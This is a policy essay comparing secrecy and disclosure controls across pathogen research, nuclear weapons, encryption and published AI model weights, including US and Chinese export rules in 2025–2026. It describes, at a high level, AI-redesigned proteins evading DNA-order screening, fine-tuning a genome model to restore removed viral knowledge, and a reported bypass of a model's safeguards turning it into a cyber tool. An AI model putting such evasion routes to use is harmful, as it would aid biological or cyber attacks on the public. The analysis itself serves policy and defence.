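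Funding agencies have good reasons to concentrate on experiments rather than papers. An experiment happens in one place, with a budget and staff the funder can identify, while a paper can spread anywhere within minutes. Stopping an experiment also prevents accidents, which withholding a paper can't do if the virus is already in a freezer. Accidents became a bigger concern in 2014, after US government laboratories mishandled anthrax and contaminated a harmless flu sample with H5N1.

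Reviewing proposals needn't burden many scientists. Holtcamp describes one survey that flagged 2.9% of 3,444 NIH progress reports as possibly dual-use. In another, reviewers flagged 1.6% of 734 projects for closer attention and found that nobody could readily use any of them to harm the public.

But banning an experiment also prevents defenders from learning from it. Infectious-disease experts quoted in *Can We Prepare for the Next Pandemic Without Studying Dangerous Pathogens?* (Infection Control Today, 2026) warned that the new restrictions could leave the country less prepared for outbreaks. Results are also hard to predict, so van der Bruggen's academy wanted advice to continue throughout a project. By his account, Fouchier's team was surprised that its experiment worked, even though Fouchier had helped to advise on the Dutch code of conduct for biosecurity.

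The equivalent choice in AI is between controlling training and controlling release. Training a leading model takes thousands of chips, so it is easy to locate. Developers are often surprised by what their models can do. However, the main American tool in biology is the threat of losing federal money, which matters far less to a company that pays for its own training. Epstein notes that even in biology, extending the rules to private research would require new regulations or a new law.

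### A paper about AI that biologists did redact

The 2026 policy does not cover purely computational work unless it involves what the government calls an "entity of concern", such as a laboratory in a hostile country. A scientist can therefore use a model to design a virus without breaking the policy, but the policy would apply to making the virus in a federally funded laboratory. A White House group will monitor AI's effect on biology.

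This makes the companies that turn designs into DNA especially important. Many screen orders by comparing each requested sequence with those of known dangerous organisms and checking who the customer is. A 2024 federal framework set rules for how recipients of federal research money buy synthetic DNA, but in his 2025 order Trump told officials to revise or replace that framework as well.

In October 2025, Science published a study of this safeguard by Bruce Wittmann, Eric Horvitz and colleagues, several of them at Microsoft. Working only on computers, they used AI tools to redesign proteins known to be harmful. Screening software often failed to recognize the new versions. The team privately warned DNA suppliers and the makers of screening software long before publishing, much as security researchers report a software flaw. Updated software caught about 97% of the designs that seemed most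 likely to work.

The published article leaves out some of the data and code. A nonprofit in Geneva, the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), holds them in tiers according to how dangerous they are. Researchers who want access must tell IBBIS who they are and what they plan to do, and sign a use agreement if approved. Microsoft gave IBBIS an endowment to fund this arrangement. The authors fulfilled a condition that the journal Science had set without success in 2011, when it asked for a written plan for sharing withheld material.

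It was also an easier case because the authors volunteered, at most a few hundred specialists needed the sensitive files, and no pandemic was threatening. The table compares the two disputes on the five points.

| | The H5N1 papers | The study of AI-designed proteins |
|---|---|---|
| What else would a user need? | A specialist laboratory, materials and a lot of skill | A DNA supplier that failed to notice, then a laboratory and skill |
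| Can defenders fix the weakness? | Slowly, with vaccines and surveillance | Mostly, by updating the screening software |
| How soon would others find it? | Quickly, since two groups had done it with well-known techniques | Quickly, since other people have similar design tools |
| Can anyone limit the disclosure or undo it? | Only before publication, and nobody would run the system | IBBIS can refuse requests, but can't recall files it has shared |
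| Does a chokepoint remain? | Control of samples, laboratories and DNA orders | DNA orders, with better screening than before |

The second row probably explains most of the difference. Wittmann's team needed secrecy mainly until suppliers had installed the update, whereas the details of the H5N1 work might have stayed dangerous for decades.

### Keeping viral data out of genome models

Some developers of biological AI models have instead published the weights but left dangerous organisms out of the training data. The best-known example is Evo 2, a model trained on DNA instead of text. The Arc Institute in California released its weights, code and training data in 2025. Its developers excluded viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms, then confirmed that the model was bad at predicting the sequences of such viruses.

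The exclusion is weak protection against a determined user, who can add the missing genomes back because they are public. Another group later fine-tuned Evo 2 on genomes of viruses that infect people and recovered part of the missing ability, much as Maiwald and colleagues did with protein models.

Excluding data would work better if the data weren't public. *A national framework for managing dual-use research of concern*, a 2026 paper, recommends secure platforms with tiers of access for high-risk datasets, so that genuine researchers can use the data and there is an audit trail of their use. A proposal in Science in February 2026 would assign biological data to "biosecurity data levels". Most data would stay open, and the strictest controls would apply to a small share of new data about how viral genes affect traits such as how easily a virus spreads.

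Such a system could do little about the 1918 genome, which has been public since 2005. It might do much more about results that laboratories haven't produced yet, especially large and expensive datasets that would let a model learn things it can't learn from existing sequences. Researchers in poorer countries would lose the most if the platform's operators didn't know them or were slow to approve them. A similar objection helped defeat redaction in 2012.

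### Do weights have a chokepoint like DNA?

The nearest equivalent to a DNA supplier is a company that sells or rents out chips. Both provide something physical to people who may already have the dangerous information. But a DNA supplier can learn something from an order about what the customer is making. A cloud company usually has to inspect a customer's work to tell whether they are running an open model on rented chips to translate menus or to plan an attack.

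A customer also needs new DNA for each new project, so suppliers get repeated chances to notice something wrong, whereas a chip works for years with every model its owner downloads. Small models need no special hardware, so there may be no seller who could check. A cloud company therefore has much less control over open weights than a DNA supplier has over a published genome, except perhaps for very large models such as Kimi K3.

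Anyone who wants to use an AI model to make a virus will probably still need DNA or a sample of a pathogen. Good screening of orders for these materials therefore protects people from misuse whether the advice came from an open-weight model, a closed one, a published paper or a textbook. If suppliers screened every order well, releasing a model with knowledge of virology would be less dangerous, and the case for withholding it on biological grounds would be weaker.

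Liu and colleagues found that AI models can also help people disguise orders to get past screening. Some suppliers don't screen, and laboratories can increasingly buy machines that make DNA on site. Screening doesn't prevent crude attacks either, such as the one in 1984, when a cult in Oregon made 751 people ill by contaminating salad bars with salmonella.

Hacking with open-weight models has no comparable point of control. An attacker who has found a flaw needs only an internet connection to exploit it, and doesn't have to place an order that someone could review.

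## What did nuclear secrecy and encryption controls achieve?

The US government tried to restrict information about both nuclear weapons and encryption, and nuclear weapons spread far more slowly. The difficulty of getting nuclear material may explain more of this difference than secrecy does. A country that wants a nuclear weapon needs plutonium or enriched uranium, which are hard to make and hard to hide, while encrypting a message takes only an ordinary computer.

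### Szilard's campaign for silence

Physicists started keeping nuclear secrets before any government asked them to. In 1933 Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had just left Nazi Germany, thought of a nuclear chain reaction, in which an atom absorbs one neutron and releases two or more, which then set off other atoms. He patented the idea and persuaded the British government to keep the patent secret, but he didn't know of an element that would behave this way. The discovery of uranium fission in December 1938 suggested that uranium might.

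*Scientists with a secret* (Weart, 1976) uses letters and interviews to reconstruct the debate among physicists over keeping fission work secret. When Szilard suggested secrecy to Enrico Fermi at Columbia University, Fermi answered "Nuts!" He thought a chain reaction was unlikely and considered publication basic to science. By March 1939, both men had found that fission releases neutrons, and German troops had marched into what was left of Czechoslovakia. Szilard and Edward Teller outvoted Fermi, who agreed to delay the Columbia papers.

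Szilard and his friends then proposed a wider scheme. Physicists would still send their papers to journals, to establish who had made each discovery first, but the journals would delay printing them. Laboratories in the United States, Britain, France and Denmark would exchange manuscripts privately. Leading British physicists, Niels Bohr and a rival group in Washington supported the plan, though Bohr doubted that anyone could keep important results from military experts.

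Frédéric Joliot's group in Paris refused. Szilard had written to Joliot in February, promising to cable if anyone agreed on secrecy. When weeks passed without a cable, the French assumed he had dropped the idea and published their discovery of the neutrons. Smyth's official American history, *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes*, attributes Joliot's refusal mainly to an American letter that had already gone to a journal. Weart found several reasons: Joliot believed in open science, doubted that everyone would keep to the agreement, needed credit for discoveries to raise money, and had read a misleading press report suggesting that the Americans were already leaking.

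On 22 April the French group published an estimate of how many neutrons each fission releases. Scientists in Britain and Germany alerted their governments, and official research began in both countries. The French group's refusal had defeated the plan, much as the unilateralist's curse would predict.

A second attempt, in 1940, worked much better. Gregory Breit, a physicist at the University of Wisconsin, asked journal editors to send papers on fission to a committee of scientists. The committee approved harmless papers for publication and circulated the rest only to a few people who needed them. Authors could expect to publish later, with the original date and an acknowledgement of their public spirit. Within weeks the scheme covered all American fission research, and the government was not involved.

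Breit had two advantages over Szilard. France was collapsing, so colleagues who had disliked secrecy now felt close to being at war. He also dealt with a handful of editors, who handled nearly all the important American papers. But in 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American and British physicists had stopped publishing on fission, and wrote to Stalin that they must be working on a bomb.

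### The withheld graphite result

A paper that the Americans withheld has become the standard example of successful scientific secrecy. The reactor they wanted to build needed a material that slows neutrons without absorbing many of them. The candidates were heavy water, which was scarce, and graphite, a form of carbon that was easier to obtain. In April 1940 Fermi and Herbert Anderson found that carbon absorbs very few neutrons. Fermi lost his temper when Szilard asked him not to publish the result, but George Pegram, a senior Columbia physicist, persuaded him to withhold it.

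The following January, Walther Bothe in Heidelberg measured a much higher absorption. The German programme gave up on graphite and relied on heavy water, which it never had enough of. Weart thought that publishing Fermi's figure might conceivably have changed the course of the war. Mark and Scher quote a similar account by Arvin Quist, who wrote a history of American security classification.

*Myths of Nuclear Graphite in World War II, with Original Translations* (Park, Herzele and Koeth, 2024) disputes much of this story, drawing on the wartime reports. The table gives the figures for pure carbon in millibarns, which measure how readily an atom absorbs a neutron.

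| Figure | Millibarns |
|---|---|
| Werner Heisenberg's estimate, Germany, 1939 | 3 |
| Anderson and Fermi's withheld result, 1940 | 3.0 |
| Bothe's result, 1941 | 7.5 |
| Most a carbon reactor could tolerate, by a German calculation | 7.8 |
| Park and colleagues' modern calculation | 3.15 |

The withheld figure was the same as the estimate Heisenberg had already given the German army. Fermi probably got it partly through experimental error, since a repeat measurement in 1942 gave 4.9. Bothe's figure was too high mainly because his graphite contained boron, which absorbs neutrons strongly, and because he and everyone else used a wrong value for how carbon scatters them. His colleague Wilhelm Hanle detected the boron within months. When the German army reviewed the project in February 1942, it knew about the impurity but thought nobody could make purer graphite in practice.

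It may have been right. The best graphite came from petroleum coke, a by-product of oil refining, and German imports of it from the United States had stopped in January 1940. The Americans nearly gave up on graphite too, but succeeded after finding unusually pure coke from a Pennsylvania oil company in the winter of 1941–42.

If Bothe had read Fermi's figure, he might have realised sooner that the problem was his graphite rather than carbon itself. But Germany would still have needed hundreds of tons of a material it couldn't make, at a time when the army wanted quick results. Secrecy may have delayed the German programme somewhat, but it probably wasn't why it failed.

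### Secret from the start

The historian Alex Wellerstein said in a 2014 interview with Grace (*Interview with Alex Wellerstein*) that many of the people who built this system expected it to end soon after the war. He thinks Szilard's campaign had only modest success in 1939 but led to lasting institutions. The physicists' own review of papers gradually became civilian government secrecy and then the military secrecy of the Manhattan Project.

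Congress made nuclear secrecy permanent with the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which it rewrote in 1954. The Act created a category of information called Restricted Data. According to a US government guide, *Subject Area Indicators and Key Word List for Restricted Data*, it covers "all data" on designing, making or using atomic weapons, on producing special nuclear material (chiefly plutonium and enriched uranium), or on using that material to produce energy. Information leaves the category only when the government removes it.

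Restricted Data is secret from the moment it exists, whereas other government information becomes secret when an official classifies it. People therefore call Restricted Data "born secret" or "born classified". Read literally, the rule covers a weapon idea that a physicist works out at home without ever having seen a government document.

In practice the government released a good deal. It published Smyth's history days after the bombing of Hiroshima, and in the 1950s it declassified much of reactor science to encourage civilian nuclear power. Vannevar Bush, the administrator who had pushed the bomb project forward, told President Truman in September 1945 that the secret lay mainly in construction details and manufacturing processes. He thought the United States couldn't keep the science from the Soviet Union without also keeping it from most American scientists. Secrecy didn't protect the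 construction details either, because Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, was passing them to Soviet agents. The Soviet Union tested a bomb in 1949.

### The Progressive case

Thirty years later the government tried to apply the rule to Howard Morland, a freelance journalist who had worked out from public sources and interviews roughly how a hydrogen bomb operates. He wanted to show that secrecy was preventing a proper public debate about nuclear weapons. The Progressive, a political magazine in Wisconsin, planned to print his article in 1979.

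In *United States v. Progressive, Inc*, Warren (1979) granted the government's request on 9 March to temporarily bar the magazine from publishing any Restricted Data in the article. Later that month he replaced this order with a preliminary injunction, meant to last until a full trial. Judge Warren doubted that the article was a do-it-yourself guide, because building a hydrogen bomb takes a large industry and many skilled people, but he thought it might help a medium-sized country to move faster. He reasoned that wrongly stopping the article would damage the freedom of the press, while wrongly allowing it might contribute to a nuclear war, which no later ruling could put right. His argument resembles the one for delaying an irreversible release of model weights.

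The injunction lasted about six months. Charles Hansen, a computer programmer who studied nuclear weapons as a hobby, described ideas similar to Morland's in a letter to a US senator. A small newspaper, the Madison Press Connection, printed the letter on 16 September. The government dropped its case the next day, and the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Seventh Circuit dismissed the appeal on 1 October. The Progressive published Morland's article in November. Independent experts argued that the article contained no real secret, according to Today in Civil Liberties History's *The Secret That Exploded*.

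Parker (2009) writes in *United States v. Progressive Inc. (W.D. Wis.) (1979)* that Warren's opinion still provides a precedent. The precedent is limited because a trial judge's preliminary order doesn't bind other courts. No appeal court confirmed or overturned the rule that the government can treat a private citizen's own deductions as secret.

An injunction against one magazine couldn't stop other people from deducing the same things, and the lawsuit gave them a reason to try. It also showed readers that the government took Morland's article seriously, which is what Bostrom calls an attention hazard. No country is known to have built a hydrogen bomb with the article's help.

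### The Nth Country Experiment

The government already had evidence of how much outsiders could work out. In 1964 the Livermore weapons laboratory in California asked two young physicists with recent doctorates to design a nuclear weapon from unclassified sources. A third joined them the next year. According to a National Security Archive (2025) briefing on the newly declassified records, the physicists could communicate with the supervising committee only in writing, so that nobody could give them a hint through a facial expression.

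They finished after about three person-years of work. One of them later recalled James Frank, an experienced weapons designer at Livermore, saying that their bomb would have been of the same order of magnitude as the one dropped on Hiroshima. They thought they had two advantages over the far more experienced scientists of the Manhattan Project. They knew that a bomb was possible, and they had two decades of published physics and engineering to read.

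The experiment has limits as evidence. Nobody built the bomb. According to the Nuclear Museum, two experts critiqued the design, but heavy redactions make it hard to tell how serious their objections were. Frank doubted that just any three physicists could have done it, since these three were in the top quarter of American physicists with doctorates. They also had access to Livermore's computers.

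Still, the three salaries spent on the design were trivial compared with the cost of producing the plutonium. The project estimated that a reactor and processing plants would cost about $60 million, plus $10 million a year to run, with a staff of several hundred. A country that could afford the plants could also find a few good physicists.

President Kennedy warned in 1963 that there might be 15 or 20 nuclear powers by the 1970s. There are nine today. Mark and Scher suggest that secrecy may have helped, but inspections, the 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty and American promises to defend allies also gave countries reasons or means to go without nuclear weapons. By the late 1960s, secrecy about the basic design of a fission bomb was probably a minor obstacle for a capable state. *Is Nuclear Secrecy Worth the Costs?*, a National Interest article on Wellerstein's history of nuclear secrecy, also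 argues that secrecy has limited value against proliferation and adds that it has stifled public debate.

In the 1970s the Pakistani engineer Abdul Qadeer Khan took designs for uranium-enriching centrifuges from his job in the Netherlands. Pakistan used them for its weapons programme, and Khan's network later sold the technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea. His case suggests that secrecy is most useful when it protects a chokepoint. The designs were dangerous because they helped countries make weapons-grade uranium, the one bomb ingredient they couldn't easily buy.

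### Cryptographers and the National Security Agency

In the 1970s American officials also tried to slow publication in cryptography, which until then had been largely confined to intelligence agencies. In 1976 Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman, at Stanford, published a way for two people who have never met to agree on a secret key. The next year three researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) devised RSA, a practical system based on a similar idea.

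In July 1977 an employee of the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, wrote to an engineering society whose members were about to discuss encryption research at a conference, warning that they might be breaking arms export law. The NSA said he had written on his own initiative. MIT stopped mailing the RSA paper while its lawyers considered the risk, then sent copies to the thousands of Scientific American readers who had requested it. At the conference, Hellman presented his students' papers himself because a prosecution would have hurt them more than him.

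The NSA later tried voluntary review. In 1981 a committee of academics and officials agreed that researchers could send the agency their papers before publication. The scheme resembled Breit's, but without a war researchers had less reason to accept it, and the reviewers had an interest in keeping other people's encryption weak. Some researchers took part, but the scheme never controlled what the field published.

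Secrecy wouldn't have kept the main idea from the public for long anyway. Clifford Cocks, a mathematician at the British intelligence agency GCHQ, found an equivalent of RSA in 1973. GCHQ kept it secret until 1997, but the MIT team found it independently about four years after Cocks did.

### Open research as the rule

Officials in Washington worried more broadly that the Soviet Union was collecting American technology from universities. The National Academy of Sciences asked a panel under Dale Corson, a former president of Cornell University, to investigate. Its 1982 report, *Scientific Communication and National Security*, found that open scientific communication accounted for very little of what the Soviet Union was acquiring. The panel thought the United States would be safer staying ahead through open research than trying to hide its results.

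It allowed for a small grey area between open and classified work, where limited restrictions might make sense if a technology was developing quickly, had direct military uses and would soon give the Soviet Union a significant military benefit. The United States also had to be the only source, unless the other sources were friendly countries with equally good controls. By that last test, it would make little sense to restrict an AI training method that a Chinese laboratory had already published.

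President Reagan's 1985 directive NSDD-189 set a simple rule that fundamental research would stay open unless the government classified it. That rule later left no category for a partly secret paper on H5N1 flu. The directive defined fundamental research as science and engineering whose results people ordinarily publish, which excluded industrial development and work that companies keep secret. It did not override restrictions in existing laws, so the Atomic Energy Act still applied. It protected papers much better than software, which remained subject to export controls.

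### PGP, Bernstein and Junger

The US government classed strong encryption software as a munition, so anyone sending it abroad needed a licence. In 1991 the programmer Phil Zimmermann wrote Pretty Good Privacy (PGP), a free program that gave ordinary people strong encryption for their messages. He feared that Congress was about to require companies to let the government read their customers' communications. A friend posted PGP online, and it soon reached users in other countries.

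The US Customs Service began a criminal investigation of Zimmermann in 1993. Prosecutors dropped it in January 1996 without charging him or giving a reason. In the meantime, MIT Press had published PGP's source code as a book. The export rules didn't cover printed books, although anyone abroad could scan the pages and rebuild the program. Volunteers in Europe later did this with a newer version.

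Daniel Bernstein, a mathematics student at Berkeley, challenged the rules in court after the State Department refused him permission to share his encryption program, Snuffle, or the paper describing it. Rozenshtein (2024), in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights*, explains that a trial court and then an appeal panel ruled for Bernstein. The panel held in 1999 that cryptographers use source code to express scientific ideas, as mathematicians use equations. It declined to rule on object code, the version that computers run and people rarely read. The appeal court then withdrew the ruling to rehear the case with more judges, but the government settled first and let Bernstein post his work. The ruling therefore has no legal force, though other courts have often cited it.

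Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, wanted to put encryption programs online for a course on computers and the law. Officials told him that he could export the printed chapter containing the code but would need a licence for the electronic version. In 2000 another appeal court held that source code is a way of exchanging ideas about programming and that the First Amendment protects it. It didn't say that such protection always defeats a claim of national security. (How far these cases help someone who wants to publish weights is a question for the courts.)

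### What the government was trying to protect

The government had serious reasons for these controls. The FBI feared that court-approved wiretaps on kidnappers and drug dealers would become useless if agents heard only noise. The NSA wanted to keep reading foreign communications. Neither agency needed to stop every determined user, because most people use whatever encryption comes with a product. If American companies couldn't export strong encryption, most of the world's software would come with weak encryption or none.

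For a while, they largely got this. Many exported programs in the 1990s used 40-bit keys, which have about a trillion possible values. Each extra bit doubles the number, so the 128-bit keys sold at home had about 300 trillion trillion times as many. Some companies sold the weak version everywhere to avoid maintaining two. In 1995 a French student broke a 40-bit key in about eight days using computers at his workplace and nearby universities.

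The controls therefore delayed ordinary users much more than serious criminals or foreign agencies, who could download PGP or write their own programs. This helped an agency that wanted to read ordinary traffic, but it also made shoppers and businesses easier to steal from. In 2015, after the policy had ended, researchers discovered that attackers could still trick many websites into accepting the weak export keys.

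In 1993 the Clinton administration offered a compromise called the Clipper chip, which would strongly encrypt telephone calls while government agencies held copies of the keys to use with legal authority. Few people wanted a telephone with that feature, and foreign customers had especially little reason to buy one. The following year a researcher showed that users could get around the government's access.

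In January 2000 the Commerce Department let companies export most consumer encryption products of any strength after one technical review. People could post source code publicly if they notified the government. Several weaknesses had made the old policy hard to sustain:

- The code was tiny. In the 1990s, protesters printed a working version of RSA on T-shirts.
- Banks and online shops needed encryption as much as spies did, so companies lobbied hard against the rules.
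- Copying the code cost nothing, and customs officers couldn't inspect the internet.
- Foreign companies sold it too. A 1999 survey from George Washington University counted 805 encryption products made in 35 countries outside the United States.

The last of these probably mattered most to politicians, because the rules were costing American companies sales without keeping encryption from anyone willing to buy abroad.

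### How the two fields compare

On the five points for comparing AI with other fields, nuclear weapons and encryption differ most in what a user still needs after reading the information.

| | Nuclear weapons | Encryption |
|---|---|---|
| What else does a user need? | Plutonium or enriched uranium, a large industry and practical skill | An ordinary computer |
| Can defenders fix the weakness? | No, though treaties and deterrence reduce the danger | Partly, since police can seize devices or use informers |
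| How soon would others find it? | Within a few years for a capable state, and sooner with spies | Within about four years for RSA |
| Can anyone limit the disclosure or undo it? | Scientists and governments limited it for years, but couldn't undo leaks | Hardly, once the code was online or in print |
| Does a chokepoint remain? | Yes, the nuclear material | Only large software companies, which choose what most people use |

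The second row fits encryption badly because encryption is a defence. Most users were vulnerable because they lacked it, and publication helped to fix that.

### Are AI chips like fissile material?

Mark and Scher write that if chips are "the fissile material of the future", algorithmic advances are the nuclear science. Few companies can make advanced AI chips, and a laboratory with a published training recipe but no chips is much like a country with a bomb design but no plutonium.

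The comparison works much less well for published weights. Every new bomb needs more plutonium, but anyone who copies a model needs far fewer chips to run it than were used to train it. Controlling chips can therefore limit who trains a model without doing much to limit who uses it later, except for models as large as Kimi K3.

The computing power needed for a given level of AI ability also keeps falling as algorithms improve, whereas physics sets a minimum for how much plutonium a given bomb design needs. Published recipes can therefore weaken chip controls over time, somewhat as Khan's centrifuge designs made enriched uranium easier to obtain.

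Inspectors would also find AI harder to monitor than nuclear material. Plutonium has few civilian uses, so an unexplained supply is suspicious in itself. But companies buy AI chips in enormous numbers for ordinary business, and customers can rent them from another country. An inspector who finds a data centre still has to learn what it is computing.

### Are weights like encryption code?

Published model weights spread much as PGP did. People can easily copy them across borders, and many want them for harmless reasons. Foreign developers also publish competitive models. American software firms complained in the 1990s that encryption controls were giving the market away to foreigners, and a government that banned only its own companies from publishing weights would face the same complaint.

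Model weights resemble encryption much less before they are published. A competent programmer who has read the RSA paper can write a working version in an afternoon, but nobody can rebuild a model's weights from a paper without paying for the training. Weights are also too large to print on a T-shirt, as protesters did with encryption code. Kimi K3's 2.8 trillion weights would fill hundreds of millions of pages, even at several thousand numbers to a page. The few organizations able to train such a model are easy to identify, so a country that chose to enforce a rule about first publication could at least apply it to the right people.

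Encryption software and model weights also differ in what they can do. Encryption mostly protects its user, and the government objected that it protected criminals too. Nearly everyone turned out to need strong encryption all the time, which made the difficulties it caused the police easier to accept. Open weights also have many harmless users, but an attacker can use them directly against other people, for example to look for flaws in a hospital's network or to learn a laboratory technique, and encryption software couldn't do either. The good outcome with encryption is therefore weak evidence that publishing every model would turn out equally well.

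## How does the law treat published weights and research?

US export law favours publication, as it did with printed encryption code in the 1990s. The result is odder for AI, because the government can control a model that a company keeps on its own servers but not one whose weights the company has posted for anyone to download.

### The exclusion for published information

The Export Administration Regulations, administered by the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), cover software and technical information as well as goods. They don't apply to unclassified software or technical information that is "published". The eCFR's *§ 734.7 Published* defines this as anything the public can obtain without restrictions on passing it on, such as a library book, a talk at an open conference or a file on a public website. A manuscript, dataset or algorithm also counts if a researcher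 sends it to a foreign editor or reviewer and intends it to become public on acceptance. An American in Ron Fouchier's position would therefore not normally need a licence under these rules to send his flu paper abroad.

The exclusion makes sense for a textbook, because a foreign government can buy a copy. It makes less sense for a file that nobody outside the company has yet, because posting it causes the spread that export controls are meant to prevent.

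The law also treats managed access more strictly than open release. If BIS required a licence to send a certain model's weights abroad, a developer could still publish the weights for everyone without one, but would need licences to share them with fifty vetted foreign researchers who had agreed not to pass them on.

BIS has made two exceptions to the exclusion. It still controls some published encryption software, and it controls certain files for making guns if someone posts them online in a form ready to load into a 3D printer or a computer-controlled machine tool. The gun exception is the closer precedent for weights because it distinguishes a file that a machine can use directly from a description that a person has to read. BIS could presumably write a third exception for the weights of very capable models, but it would have to defend the rule in court and would have little power over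 developers abroad.

### The 2025 rule on closed weights

In January 2025, a week before President Biden left office, BIS issued a rule called the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion. It mostly limited sales of AI chips, but it also put weights on the export control list. The law firm Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* (2025) explains that developers would need a licence to send a closed model's weights anywhere abroad if training it had taken more than 10²⁶ operations. That was about twice as many as the most advanced models had needed at the time. BIS would normally refuse a licence unless the recipient had its headquarters in the United States or one of 18 friendly places, such as Britain, Japan and Taiwan.

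The rule did not apply to open-weight models, however capable. *The Parting Blow*, a summary by the law firm ArentFox Schiff, attributes this to the exclusion for published information.

Open models would also have loosened the controls on closed ones. A closed model needed no licence if it had taken less training than a developer would need to match the best open-weight model. This is marginal-risk reasoning, and it has the usual weakness that each better open release, whether from a Chinese or an American company, would have raised the threshold for control.

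Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply. On 13 May, the Trump administration announced that it was rescinding the rule, which it said had "stifled American innovation". BIS formally repealed it only in November 2026, as part of a new rule about chips. According to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026), BIS stated in the new rule that nobody had enforced the 2025 one.

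The Bureau of Industry and Security wrote the November rule to stop companies from getting round the chip controls by renting computing power in third countries (*BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology*, 2026). Exporters now need a licence to send chips to a data centre that will give companies from China and 21 other countries more computing power than about 750 NVIDIA H100 chips provide. By a rough calculation, 750 H100s running at 40% of their top speed would take more than ten years to perform 10²⁶ operations. Like other chip controls, the rule therefore limits training much more than the use of published weights. Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that export controls can still work after publication, but only at the right chokepoints.

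### The order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop foreign nationals from using its two newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. The order covered foreign nationals in the United States and abroad, including Anthropic employees. Anthropic couldn't reliably sort its users by nationality, so within hours it disabled both models for everyone. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, called the order the government's first use of export controls to restrict access to an AI model.

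The order was an "is informed" letter, which BIS can use to tell one company privately that it now needs a licence, without first publishing a rule or inviting comments. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that the letter cited a provision on military intelligence in a defined set of countries, including Russia and China, yet it covered foreigners from every country. The letter also didn't explain what military-intelligence use the models served.

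The two sides disagreed about how dangerous Fable was. David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI czar, said a trusted partner had found a way past Fable's safeguards that made it work as a cyber weapon, and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic said the method was narrow and had exposed a handful of minor flaws, which other public models could also find. If Anthropic was right, Fable added little risk beyond that of other public models, and the order protected hardly anyone.

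### Is using a model an export?

A foreigner who types a question into Fable receives an answer, but the weights stay on Anthropic's servers. The legality of the order depends on what, if anything, has been exported. Rozenshtein considers three possibilities:

- **The weights.** They are the clearest example of controlled technology, but a control on them would affect only the foreign employees who handle them.
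- **The answers.** The regulations define technology to include information necessary to develop or use a controlled item, so some answers might qualify. But the letter named the models and no particular kind of answer.
- **Access to the running model.** This is what the letter seems to have meant, and it has the weakest legal support.

Giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States can count as an export to that person's country, but only if it is a "release" of the technology. BIS explained in 2016 that potential access isn't a release, and it has treated cloud computing as a service outside the regulations, according to Harvard Law Review. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill, the Remote Access Security Act, to extend export controls to remote use, which suggests that existing law doesn't cover it.

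The Commerce Department could reply that a rival can copy a model's abilities by distilling its answers. The Harvard Law Review compares this to reconstructing a program's source code from its object code, the version that computers run. Programmers can sometimes do this with great effort, yet giving object code to a foreigner in the United States doesn't count as an export. The comparison probably understates the danger, since distillation has worked well and cheaply on small models. But that danger is a better argument for changing the law than for treating every foreign customer's conversation as a release of the model.

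A legal-technology company sued over the order on 23 June. Anthropic might also invoke the published-information exclusion, a defence that Harvard Law Review calls plausible. It seems doubtful, because the public could buy answers from Fable but couldn't get the model itself. Anthropic would have had a much stronger claim if it had posted the weights online.

Controlling models' answers would also be difficult. An article in Just Security argues that leading models can probably generate information that export law already controls, but that the law was designed for separate transfers of fixed information between known parties. A model can generate a new answer for an anonymous user at any time. If the model is open-weight, its developer doesn't know that the user has asked.

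### The dispute over Chinese open models

Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 a month after the order. Some officials suggested restricting Chinese open models in retaliation for alleged distillation of American ones. Export controls are poorly suited to this because they govern what leaves the United States, and an American who downloads Kimi K3 is importing it. The government's powers over foreign communications technology would be a better basis for a ban.

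Nvidia and other companies responded with the industry letter warning against premature restrictions. OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed it later, according to The Decoder's *US reportedly favors selective bans over blanket restrictions*. The article also cites a New York Times report that the White House preferred banning particular models to imposing a general ban, and that OpenAI and Anthropic were privately lobbying for limits on Chinese open models. Competition from cheaper Chinese models would give both companies a commercial motive. If the report is right, OpenAI was lobbying against some of the openness it had publicly defended. Anthropic's position is less clearly inconsistent, because Dario Amodei had denied wanting a ban on open weights but had asked for mandatory testing of capable models.

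In June, President Trump signed an executive order that set up a voluntary programme for companies to submit advanced models for government review. On 4 August, officials told American AI companies that the programme would not cover open-weight models from China, according to unnamed people quoted in The Straits Times' *China's open-weight AI models to be spared US tests, sources say*. Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, said regulation would be "obsolete 48 hours after" it had gone through the official process.

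The exemption doesn't stop the government from testing these models once they are public, as it did with K3. But by then, the results can only show defenders what to expect, whereas testing before release might lead a developer to delay or change the model.

An article in Tech Policy Press agrees with the industry that banning open models would be a terrible idea, but denies that this justifies exempting them from rules to reduce risk. An essay in Just Security makes the industry's case on strategic grounds. It argues that most governments, universities and start-ups can't afford to build a leading model, so they would build on Chinese models if the United States shut down its open-weight development. This is a good objection to banning American releases, but a much weaker one to a testing requirement that would delay them by a few weeks.

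By mid-October the US government had not banned Chinese open models generally or put their developers on its export blacklist over distillation. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) describes narrower responses, including limits on government purchases and technical defences by American laboratories.

### China proposes limits of its own

The next serious threat to Chinese open weights was a proposal by two Chinese ministries, on 16 October 2026, to add 40 technologies to the country's export control list, 23 of them related to AI. Shivam (2026), in *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem*, reports that the draft's thresholds for models include 10²⁶ training operations, two trillion weights and a world top-ten ranking on relevant leaderboards. Kimi K3, with 2.8 trillion weights, exceeds the size threshold. The controls would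 not cover access through an API, a website or an app.

The Chinese draft does not restrict hosted access but might restrict published files. This is almost the reverse of American policy in June, when the Commerce Department tried to restrict access to a hosted model under rules that exclude published files.

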